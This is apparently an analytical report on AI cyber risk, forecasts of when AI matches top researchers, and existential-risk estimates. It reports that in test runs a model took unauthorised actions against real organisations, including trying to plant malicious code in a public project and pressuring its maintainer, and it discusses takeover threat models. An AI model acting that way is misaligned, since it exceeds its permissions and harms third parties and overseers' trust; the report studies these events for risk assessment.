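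AISI's case was different because it had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs in July. In ten of them, models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and pressured the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm and repeated this finding in October (AISI (2026)). But it also wrote that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on people being vigilant.

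The known harm from all these incidents was small, mostly exposed data, deleted records and the work of cleaning up. However, neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that no intrusion has happened.

### Access, patching and the number of attempts

A model that can break into systems is a hazard. The risk also depends on who can use it, how many systems have unpatched flaws, and how many attempts attackers can afford.

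Access to the strongest models has been narrow. In June the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended both. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that after the controls ended, Mythos 5 returned only to a limited group of approved American organisations, while Fable 5 was cleared for wider release. Anthropic says the filters on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its July incidents. But OpenAI expects that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be as capable as its own. People who download an open model can run it without the developer's filters, so exposure could grow quickly even if the best models stopped improving.

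Many organisations patch flaws more slowly than attackers exploit them. NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use by attackers had shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. An organisation that installs patches once a month can therefore be exposed for weeks. NCSC also expected a "digital divide", with a large proportion of systems falling behind. In a survey for IBM (2026), more than half of organisations used AI agents to detect and contain attacks, but only 18% used them to manage known flaws.

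The risk of a successful cyberattack depends partly on the number of attempts, because small chances add up over many attempts as they do over many years. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of success, 100 attempts have about a 10% chance of getting in somewhere, and 5,000 attempts have a 99% chance. The price of each attempt matters just as much. If an attempt costs $100, a successful break-in costs $100,000 on average, so a criminal who can make $50,000 from one has no financial reason to try. If the price falls to $10, a break-in costs $10,000 and the same attack becomes very profitable, even though the model is no better at it. Attacks could therefore increase suddenly as AI gets cheaper.

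### What criminals and states have done

The best evidence of malicious use comes from individual cases. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude for espionage, and that the AI had carried out much of the operation. The security blog mbgsec (2025) accepted that AI had given the attackers important new abilities, but complained that the attackers were easy to spot and that Anthropic had published no technical data for others to check.

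In May 2026 Google said that criminals had used an AI model to find a zero-day in a popular administration tool. Fortune (2026) reported that Google disrupted the operation before it did any damage. In September Google described a financially motivated attacker whose AI agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026). The agents solved technical problems by themselves after the attacker had broken in and set them up.

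Several broader measurements disagree widely. Nairametrics' *AI cyberattacks surge 56%, cost businesses $6.04 million per breach* (2026) reports the figures from INTERPOL and the FBI, and CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* reports those from the security company Semperis.

| Organisation | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Malicious breaches that involved AI | 25% |
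| INTERPOL | Reported cybercrimes in Africa that involved AI | 55% |
| Semperis | Ransomware victims who said attackers used AI | 84% |
| FBI | American losses linked to AI in 2025 | $893 million |

The three percentages cover different crimes and places, but much of the gap between them probably comes from what people count as AI involvement. Semperis asked victims, who often cannot know how an attacker prepared. IBM and Semperis also sell security products, so alarming numbers help their business.

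IBM's "56% increase" is the rise in the share of malicious breaches involving AI, from about 16% to 25%. We cannot tell from this whether the number of breaches rose. Fake voices, videos and identities accounted for 45% of the AI-driven attacks, and AI-written phishing and other messages for 17%. Together, 62% of the attacks used AI for deception, the use that NCSC had put first in 2024. AI-generated malware accounted for 19%. Breaches involving AI cost about $1 million more on average than other malicious breaches, but this may be because attackers use AI more often against targets with more to lose.

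For comparison, the FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses from all internet crime in 2024, so the AI-linked losses for 2025 equal about 5% of that. Even this figure is hard to interpret as harm caused by AI, because a scam that used a chatbot counts toward it even if the scammer would have stolen the same money with an email they wrote themselves.

None of these figures shows how many break-ins depended on a flaw that AI found, how many AI-run attempts failed, or how much damage would have happened without AI. Those numbers would connect the tests of Mythos Preview to actual losses.

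### The outages of November 2026

In one week in November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the NSA. The FAA outage stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. Many people suspected AI or a cyberattack. The researcher Rohit Krishnan calculated that this was probably the worst run of technology outages in 13 years, according to TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years*.

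The explanations for the outages differed. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix, old equipment at the FAA was overloaded, JPMorgan Chase had a software bug, and an internal update went wrong at Apple. The US government saw no sign that the outages were connected or caused by attackers, and Microsoft said AI agents had not caused its failure (KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). An event that happens by chance about once in 13 years has a 7% chance of happening in any given year, so the cluster alone is weak evidence of a common cause.

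The NSA's outage was linked to AI. AI had helped people find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and the authorities had urged everyone to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had not restarted properly after patching (Head Topics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott*). If Clayton is right, AI contributed to a disruption that involved no attacker, and a count of attacks alone would miss it. The week's other six outages have no known connection to AI, so blaming AI for all of them would overstate its role.

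### Whether the risk arrived early

NCSC's forecasts look fairly good against this record, with one important exception.

| Forecast | NCSC's judgement | What is known by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More numerous and damaging attacks by early 2026 | Almost certain | Reported AI use has risen, but nobody has isolated its effect |
| AI helps skilled attackers find and use zero-days by 2027 | Highly likely | Google caught criminals doing this |
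| Fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | OpenAI's models did this in a test, but humans set up the documented criminal attacks |

Models carried out an advanced attack on a real company without human direction only 14 months after NCSC called such attacks unlikely before 2027. This partly supports the view that a long-horizon risk arrived early. But a one in three chance within two years was never a long-horizon risk, and events with that probability should happen fairly often. The jump in ability was also modest, since on Epoch's trend models would have reached the level of Mythos Preview by about November 2026 anyway.

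The evidence better fits the other reading, that the capability arrived without widespread harm. The intrusions during tests did limited damage, and most of the measured criminal use is fraud that does not require a model like Mythos. Sceptics can also point out that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which is nearly as good as Mythos on many tests, and no cyber catastrophe followed.

That offers some reassurance about models of that strength with safeguards. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if anyone could use a Mythos-class model without safeguards, because that has not been tried. Mythos Preview has been publicly known for only eight months, and almost all its users have been defenders. Epoch expects that if access became wide, successful attacks would increase greatly unless patching became much faster. If open models reach that level within a year, an organisation that needs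 two years to modernise its patching is already late, even if it has never suffered an AI-run attack.

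## When AI will match the best human researchers: forecasts of the date

NCSC's cyber forecasts covered only the next two or three years, so events have already tested most of them. Forecasters disagree much more about when AI will match the best human researchers. Some expect it in 2027, while others think it could take decades. This date matters more than most because an AI as good at AI research as the best people could make every later advance come sooner.

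Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI*, explains how AI progress could speed itself up. A company hands much of its coding and experimenting to its AI, so it finishes the next model sooner. That model does even more of the work, so the one after it arrives sooner still. People call this recursive self-improvement, and an extreme version an intelligence explosion.

Suppose the next model takes 12 months to develop, and each new model makes research 50% faster. The first ten models would then take just under three years instead of ten. But good ideas get harder to find. If each model needs 50% more work than the one before, the two effects cancel and every model takes 12 months. Nobody knows which effect will be stronger. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concluded in *When AI Builds AI* that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule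 one out.

If the later steps did follow within months, governments would need to have their defences ready before AI matched the best researchers. (Whether the result would be a catastrophe is a separate question.)

### What the forecasters are dating

AI timelines often refer to different milestones. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, uses several. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, and its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) focuses on a "Superhuman AI Researcher", the milestone closest to this section's question. The blogger Scott Alexander gives his own definition of AGI in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. The philosopher Toby Ord forecasts the arrival of "transformative AI" in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, and also cites a forecast by Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI.

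| Milestone | What it requires | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026: median mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | AI Futures Project, November 2026: probably 2027 |
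| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI beats top human experts at virtually all tasks | AI Futures Project, November 2026: 35–65% before 2028 |
| AGI | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Alexander, June 2026: 50% by 2034 |
| Transformative AI | AI could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and is doubling the pace of science and technology | Ord, March 2026: median 2038 |
| Full automation of remote work | AI does all the work that people now do remotely | Erdil, about 2025: median 2045 |

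These dates differ partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they are forecasting different things. Definitions matter even when the same people date two milestones. Alexander thinks there is only an even chance that AI will be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them, so his median for AI doing half of those jobs would be somewhere in the 2040s. A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues asked two questions that sound almost the same. The combined median was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation.

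### Extending the trend in task length

The best-known method comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models a large set of tasks that people have also done and rates each task by how long people took, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time (some charts use 80%). The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that the horizon was doubling about every four months, whereas it had previously doubled every seven.

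To turn this into a date, a forecaster has to choose how long a task an AI must complete to count as a researcher. Suppose the horizon is now 20 hours, and the test is a project that takes a person one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to grow 100-fold, which is 6.6 doublings.

| Project AI must complete | Wait if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
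|---|---|---|
| One working year | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| Ten working years | 3.3 years | 5.8 years |

Counted from December 2026, these dates run from early 2029 to late 2032. If the project is ten times longer, the date is 13 months later at the faster rate. An error in the present horizon also shifts the date by a fixed amount, but an error in the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion.

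The doubling time is also more reliable than the time horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but if horizons double every four months, that would shift the forecast date by less than five months.

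The most important assumption is that progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to research. AI companies train models partly by rewarding correct results, which works best when a computer can check them, so models have become much better at such tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the time horizon on easily checked software tasks at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon is two or three times shorter than on METR's. The gap between the easily checked tasks and the randomly chosen ones is therefore 40 to 60 times, so the same model can look almost two years more advanced on the first kind than on the second.

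*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is a serious weakness, since much of a researcher's job is choosing what to test. But models' judgement may be improving too. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects, and Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

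In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam says he thinks the forecasts are already failing. He compares them with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. On OpenAI's internal work, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's original scenario implied. Slower growth, if it continues, is a bigger problem for the forecasts than a low starting point, because it delays every later date. However, five months is a short period for estimating a growth rate, and Naam had little data from Anthropic, where the evidence of acceleration is strongest.

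### Measuring how much AI already speeds up research

Another method starts with how much AI is already speeding up AI research. METR staff worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 and reported their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reprints the main ones. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

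METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part when it began in late 2025. It was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in computing power for training. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

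The estimated doubling may be too high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caveats that the index covers easily checked tasks and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the data, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

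Readers also have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said explaining what drives the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap. METR took no payment and saw data that almost no other outsider has seen, so its judgement deserves weight. But the redactions cover the reasons for the 80% figure. A forecast of recursive self-improvement depends heavily on that figure, because a speed-up that AI causes could grow as AI improves, while one from a one-off discovery might fade.

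Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling overall progress requires a far larger boost to the researchers themselves. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the Anthropic study. The argument has four steps:

- Progress comes from more computing power and from better algorithms. Suppose each normally contributes one unit a year. To get four units instead of two while computing power still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Algorithmic progress therefore has to triple. Under other reasonable assumptions it has to rise about 2.5-fold.
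- Not all of the speed-up comes from AI, so Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
- Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of two to three, which is four to nine times.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace for several months takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much as people could do without AI.

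Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to ten, but both numbers are shaky. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing, and noted that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

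The step from labour to progress is just as uncertain. If labour mattered half as much as experiments, tripling algorithmic progress would take 27 times the labour instead of nine. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that overall progress would double once researchers worked about five times as fast. Anthropic's published estimate implied that they would need to work something like 40 times as fast. A 12-fold speedup would therefore put Anthropic well past a doubling by Redwood's estimate, but far short of one by Anthropic's own.

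Anthropic has also tried to measure AI's share of the work directly, using a prototype index it introduced in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains, the company examined Slack messages and other work records and rated its research on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI working alone). At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. In more than 90% of the work, AI did at least large parts of the task under close direction, but none reached AL5.

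Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring how much of its AI R&D Claude leads, and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Even if the numbers are right, two data points are too few to show the shape of the curve. Claude's share would reach 90% around the end of 2027 if it keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, but by about February 2027 if it follows the S-shaped curve common for new technologies. Leading 90% of tasks could still be some way short of a Superhuman AI Researcher if the remaining 10% includes deciding what to work on.

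### Base rates and surveys

A base-rate forecast starts from how long people have tried without success. AI research began as a field in 1956 and has not produced an AI that matches the best researchers in the 70 years since. Laplace's rule, which gave a 1.2% chance of nuclear use next year, gives a 12% chance that such an AI arrives in the next ten years.

The main weakness is again that the rule counts every year equally, even though far more people and computers work on AI now than in 1956. If the next five years contain as much research as the previous 70, applying the rule to the amount of research instead of the number of years gives a probability of about 50% within five years. The rule also leaves out everything known about present models, so it is useful mainly as a reminder that forecasters need to justify low probabilities too.

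Relying on surveys means assuming that people who build AI can also predict it, and the physicists of 1939 are a reason to doubt that. Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023. Forethought notes that the researchers' timelines shortened by about 30% in that one year. Even the combined forecasts had 80% ranges that stretched from years to centuries. These surveys are at least three years old and came before nearly all the evidence in this section, so they are a poor guide to current opinion.

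Over five years, the average expected wait for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about five. Without surprises, it should have fallen only to about 45. The forecasters may have responded sensibly to remarkable progress, but such a large move in one direction suggests many were too slow to expect it.

### "AI 2027" and its updates

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published the scenario "AI 2027". In the scenario, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarises it, AI agents greatly speed up AI research in 2027, AI passes human level around the middle of that year, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Many people took the title as a firm prediction. The year 2027 had been the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the group started writing, but by publication his median was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031.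 The group kept the earlier date because they still found it plausible and rewriting a nearly finished draft would have been a lot of work.

Their forecasts moved later, then earlier. Around the beginning of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder was late 2029, and three months later it was mid-2028. In August he gave an even chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. As of the November update, Lifland and colleagues all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*.

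The METR report was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to, which is five months ahead of the "AI 2027" scenario. They then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
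| Extend staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit from each extra benchmark point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | Median February 2027 |

These results fall within about 18 months of one another, but one mistake could shift many of them together, because most of the methods rely on data from Anthropic and several use the same METR estimate. At the low end of METR's range, where overall progress is 1.3 times as fast, AI would account for a speedup of only about 1.2 times. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, so he would have had no reason to change his mind.

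The calculation behind the February date also assumes the 1.7 speed-up is real. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put less than a 4% chance on a speed-up that large by November. To raise a 4% chance to even odds, evidence has to be 24 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. METR's report may be that strong, since METR saw much more than it could publish, but outsiders cannot tell. The 4% may instead have been a mistake. The blogger thezvi thinks it was, noting that Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months.

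He still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people treat this possibility as the baseline. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Nextgov/FCW reported in November that the forecasting group Sentinel had also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a goal and not a forecast.

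Forecasts can also be too early. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. 2026 is nearly over, and by August Anthropic had found no fully autonomous research in its own index.

Fewer people now expect a wait of many decades. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that "long" timelines once meant no sign of AGI for 30 years, whereas many of their supporters now say 10 or 20. Erdil's median of 2045 predates this year's evidence, and he had already moved towards earlier dates between 2023 and March 2026. In June, Alexander gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 25% chance of arriving after 2045. He allowed for the late dates partly because there might be an unknown obstacle and partly because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything".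 He also thought that too little computing power, or an inability to keep learning on the job, could delay AI. METR foresaw no shortage of computing power in the next year, but its report provides little evidence about the 2030s.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

In March 2026 Ord argued that outsiders should spread their probability over a wide range of years rather than try to decide whether short or long timelines are right, because well-informed experts disagree and each of them is uncertain. His 80% range for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years away, with a median of 2038 and about a one in five chance within five years.

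Ord's main example is Kokotajlo, probably the best-known supporter of short timelines, who at the time was forecasting when AI would be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord divided the forecast into American presidential terms. The last column, calculated from the same numbers, shows the chance that this AI arrives in each term if it has not arrived earlier.

| Term ending in | Chance | Chance if it has not happened yet |
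|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| January 2037 | 13% | 35% |
| Later, or never | 24% | |

Kokotajlo gave a nearly one in four chance that AI won't match the best human researchers until after January 2037, and a one in ten chance that it will take more than 25 years. The chance of it happening in a given period, if it hasn't happened already, rises and then falls. This makes sense because if present methods work, they will probably do so fairly soon, but if AI still hasn't reached that level by 2033, something unexpected is probably holding it back.

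The near-term part of this distribution is now out of date. In March, Kokotajlo gave only about a 10% chance that the milestone would be reached in the first year. By November, he and his colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that a similar milestone would be reached before 2028. That is a large change, but it still leaves a 35–65% chance of a later date.

Some readers accepted Ord's range but said most people should plan for the early part of it, because work done now matters more if little time is left. Others objected to the milestone. Ord's examples of "transformative" AI were AI that could take over from humanity, AI that had made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that had doubled the pace of technological progress. These could arrive years apart, and people might argue for years about whether AI could take over. Ord answered that a precise test has problems too. The date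 when AI replaces 99% of remote jobs, for example, would depend on how hard the last few jobs are to automate, and a forecaster would still have to work out how that date relates to the deadline that matters.

It is harder to decide how much weight to give each expert. Ord suggests that averaging the predictions of three well-known forecasters is a fairly good approach. That makes sense when nobody can tell who has the better evidence, but less so when only some people have seen unpublished data, as has been the case since the METR report. Even so, the report mainly concerns how fast one company is moving now. It is good evidence for putting more probability on the next two years, but much weaker evidence for ruling out the 2030s and 2040s.

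### Why a median or a most likely year misleads

In the March distribution, 2028 was the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that the AI would have arrived by then. The most likely year can therefore be a reasonable choice for a scenario but a poor prediction of when the AI will arrive.

His median, 2030, was four years away. Ord points out that most people who hear "four years" think of roughly three to five. They would not guess that the forecaster gives a 10% chance to the first year and another 10% to dates more than 25 years away. Another forecaster with the same median might give dates after 2040 a chance of only 5%, or as much as 40%.

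One reader of Ord's essay suggested giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, as Alexander already does with 2027, 2034 and 2045. Another reader doubted that most people would follow three numbers. For those people, Ord would say roughly that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Since the November updates, "can't rule out" understates how likely several of the forecasters think an arrival before 2030 is.

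Single dates also make forecasts hard to judge afterwards. Suppose one forecaster gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and another gives it 5%. If the year passes without one, someone who had found the two forecasters equally credible should now favor the second by about 70% to 30%, rather than conclude, as many people will, that the first was wrong.

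## Whether advanced AI could destroy humanity, and how soon

Building an AI that matched the best human researchers would not in itself hurt anyone. Whether that AI, or one it helped to build, could then kill everyone is a separate question, which two people from Anthropic brought into the headlines in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who was resigning, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the company, supported him and put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade above 10%, as Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports.

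The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had forecast a more than 10% chance of extinction by 2030. The forecast was for 2036, and the newspaper had confused two similar phrases, one meaning by about 2030 and the other by 2036. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1.1% a year, while 10% over four years is about 2.6%, so the error more than doubled the implied yearly risk.

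### Four things that have to happen

For AI to cause an existential catastrophe, four things have to be true:

- Somebody builds AI that is capable enough, which here means better than people at most intellectual work.
- The AI has harmful aims, either because it developed them or because a person gave it them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes the same two routes, people losing control of AI and people using it as a weapon.
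- It can get the physical means to kill nearly everyone or to cause a permanent collapse.
- Society fails to stop it in time.

The first item has a date, and the other three determine how dangerous the years after that date are. Let a(t) be the probability that capable AI first arrives in year t, which is the arrival distribution. Let r(s) be the probability that it causes a catastrophe within s years of arriving. Then

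P(catastrophe by year T) = Σ a(t) × r(T − t), adding up every arrival year t up to T.

Suppose there is a 40% chance that the AI has harmful aims, a 50% chance that it can then get the means to pursue them, and a 50% chance that society then fails to stop it. The chance of all three is 10%. If the danger is spread evenly over the first five years, r rises by two percentage points a year and then stays at 10%.

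Suppose two forecasters accept all of this and are sure that capable AI will arrive eventually, but disagree about when. To keep the calculation short, they consider just three arrival dates before 2050.

| AI arrives in | Chance of catastrophe by 2050 if so | Early forecaster's chance of this arrival | Late forecaster's chance of this arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10% | 30% | 1% |
| 2040 | 10% | 30% | 3% |
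| 2048 | 4% | 20% | 5% |
| After 2050 | 0% | 20% | 91% |
| **Total risk by 2050** | | **6.8%** | **0.6%** |

The early forecaster's estimate of the risk by 2050 is eleven times the late forecaster's, although both think AI has a 10% chance of eventually destroying humanity. That chance probably also depends on when AI arrives. Society may have had decades to prepare for an AI that arrives in 2090, so someone who expects AI late may also have reason to think it less dangerous.

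The philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied a longer chain of probabilities to estimate the risk by 2070. He gave a 65% chance that AI able to plan and act strategically would become possible and affordable, and an 80% chance that people would then have strong incentives to build and use it. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look good enough to use, and a 65% chance that some of the dangerous ones would seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth. Together, these give a 13.5% chance that all four happen. His estimate for an existential catastrophe was 5%, according to Rose Hadshar, a researcher who wrote up several such estimates with the Forecasting Research Institute.

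Carlsmith's four numbers are judgements, and small changes in them compound. Raising all four by ten percentage points gives 25%, and lowering them all by ten gives 6%. Few people could confidently claim to know any of the four to within ten points.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts on particular dangers to forecast disasters up to 2100. The participants wrote their reasons, argued in teams and revised their numbers over four stages. The institute gave prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy.

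Forecasters in 2022 could not be rewarded for being right about 2100, so for dates after 2030 the institute used "reciprocal scoring", in which people earn points by correctly predicting what the other superforecasters and experts will say. In the table, a catastrophe means that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction means that AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive. The figures are medians from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts.

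| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Much of the disagreement between the two groups is about timing, and they differ most about the near future. The experts' estimate of extinction risk is 200 times the superforecasters' by 2030, 37 times by 2050 and eight times by 2100. The experts put more than a third of the century's extinction risk before 2050, compared with about 8% for the superforecasters.

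A survey after the tournament tried to remove the effect of timing by having participants assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. For extinction by 2200, on the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%. The experts' median for 2100 was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it, while for 2200 it was little more than twice as high. Assuming an earlier arrival therefore accounts for some of the disagreement, and allowing more time for things to go wrong accounts for more.

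The superforecasters thought AI was about half as likely as nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but five times as likely to cause extinction. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Alexander, the blogger whose AGI forecast appeared earlier, suggests that this may be because an AI could deliberately hunt for survivors. He had put the chance of extinction by AI at 33% and found it awkward that both groups' estimates were so much lower. He wondered whether bad incentives had distorted the results.

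People who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk, with a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100 among the top fifth of superforecasters. This may be only weak evidence that better forecasters worry less, because superforecasters are a small group who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another. They scored better because they were good at guessing each other's views, and they were no better than the experts at guessing the experts' views.

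By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, all short-range ones on subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI benchmarks, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated how fast AI would improve. Across all 38 questions, the two groups did about equally well, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. This weakens the usual argument for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates, which is based on their forecasting record.

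*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, from 2021 to 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters predicted scores on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Both groups guessed too low, and the superforecasters missed by the widest margin. The AI experts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating the scores.

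These mistakes concern a(t), the arrival date, and are weak evidence about r. A superforecaster who now accepts that AI is coming much sooner should move towards 1%, the group's estimate for a world with AGI by 2070. Perhaps they should go somewhat higher, since an arrival in 2030 leaves 70 years for something to go wrong. The benchmark results alone would not justify going from 0.4% to Alexander's 33%.

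### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes a study the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023 to find out why people disagreed so much about the risk. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were not. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were all experts in the field, and staff at the project's funder and other members of the effective altruism movement had recommended them. For eight weeks the participants read, held video calls and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

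The two groups' forecasts barely moved. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that movement had little to do with the discussions. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

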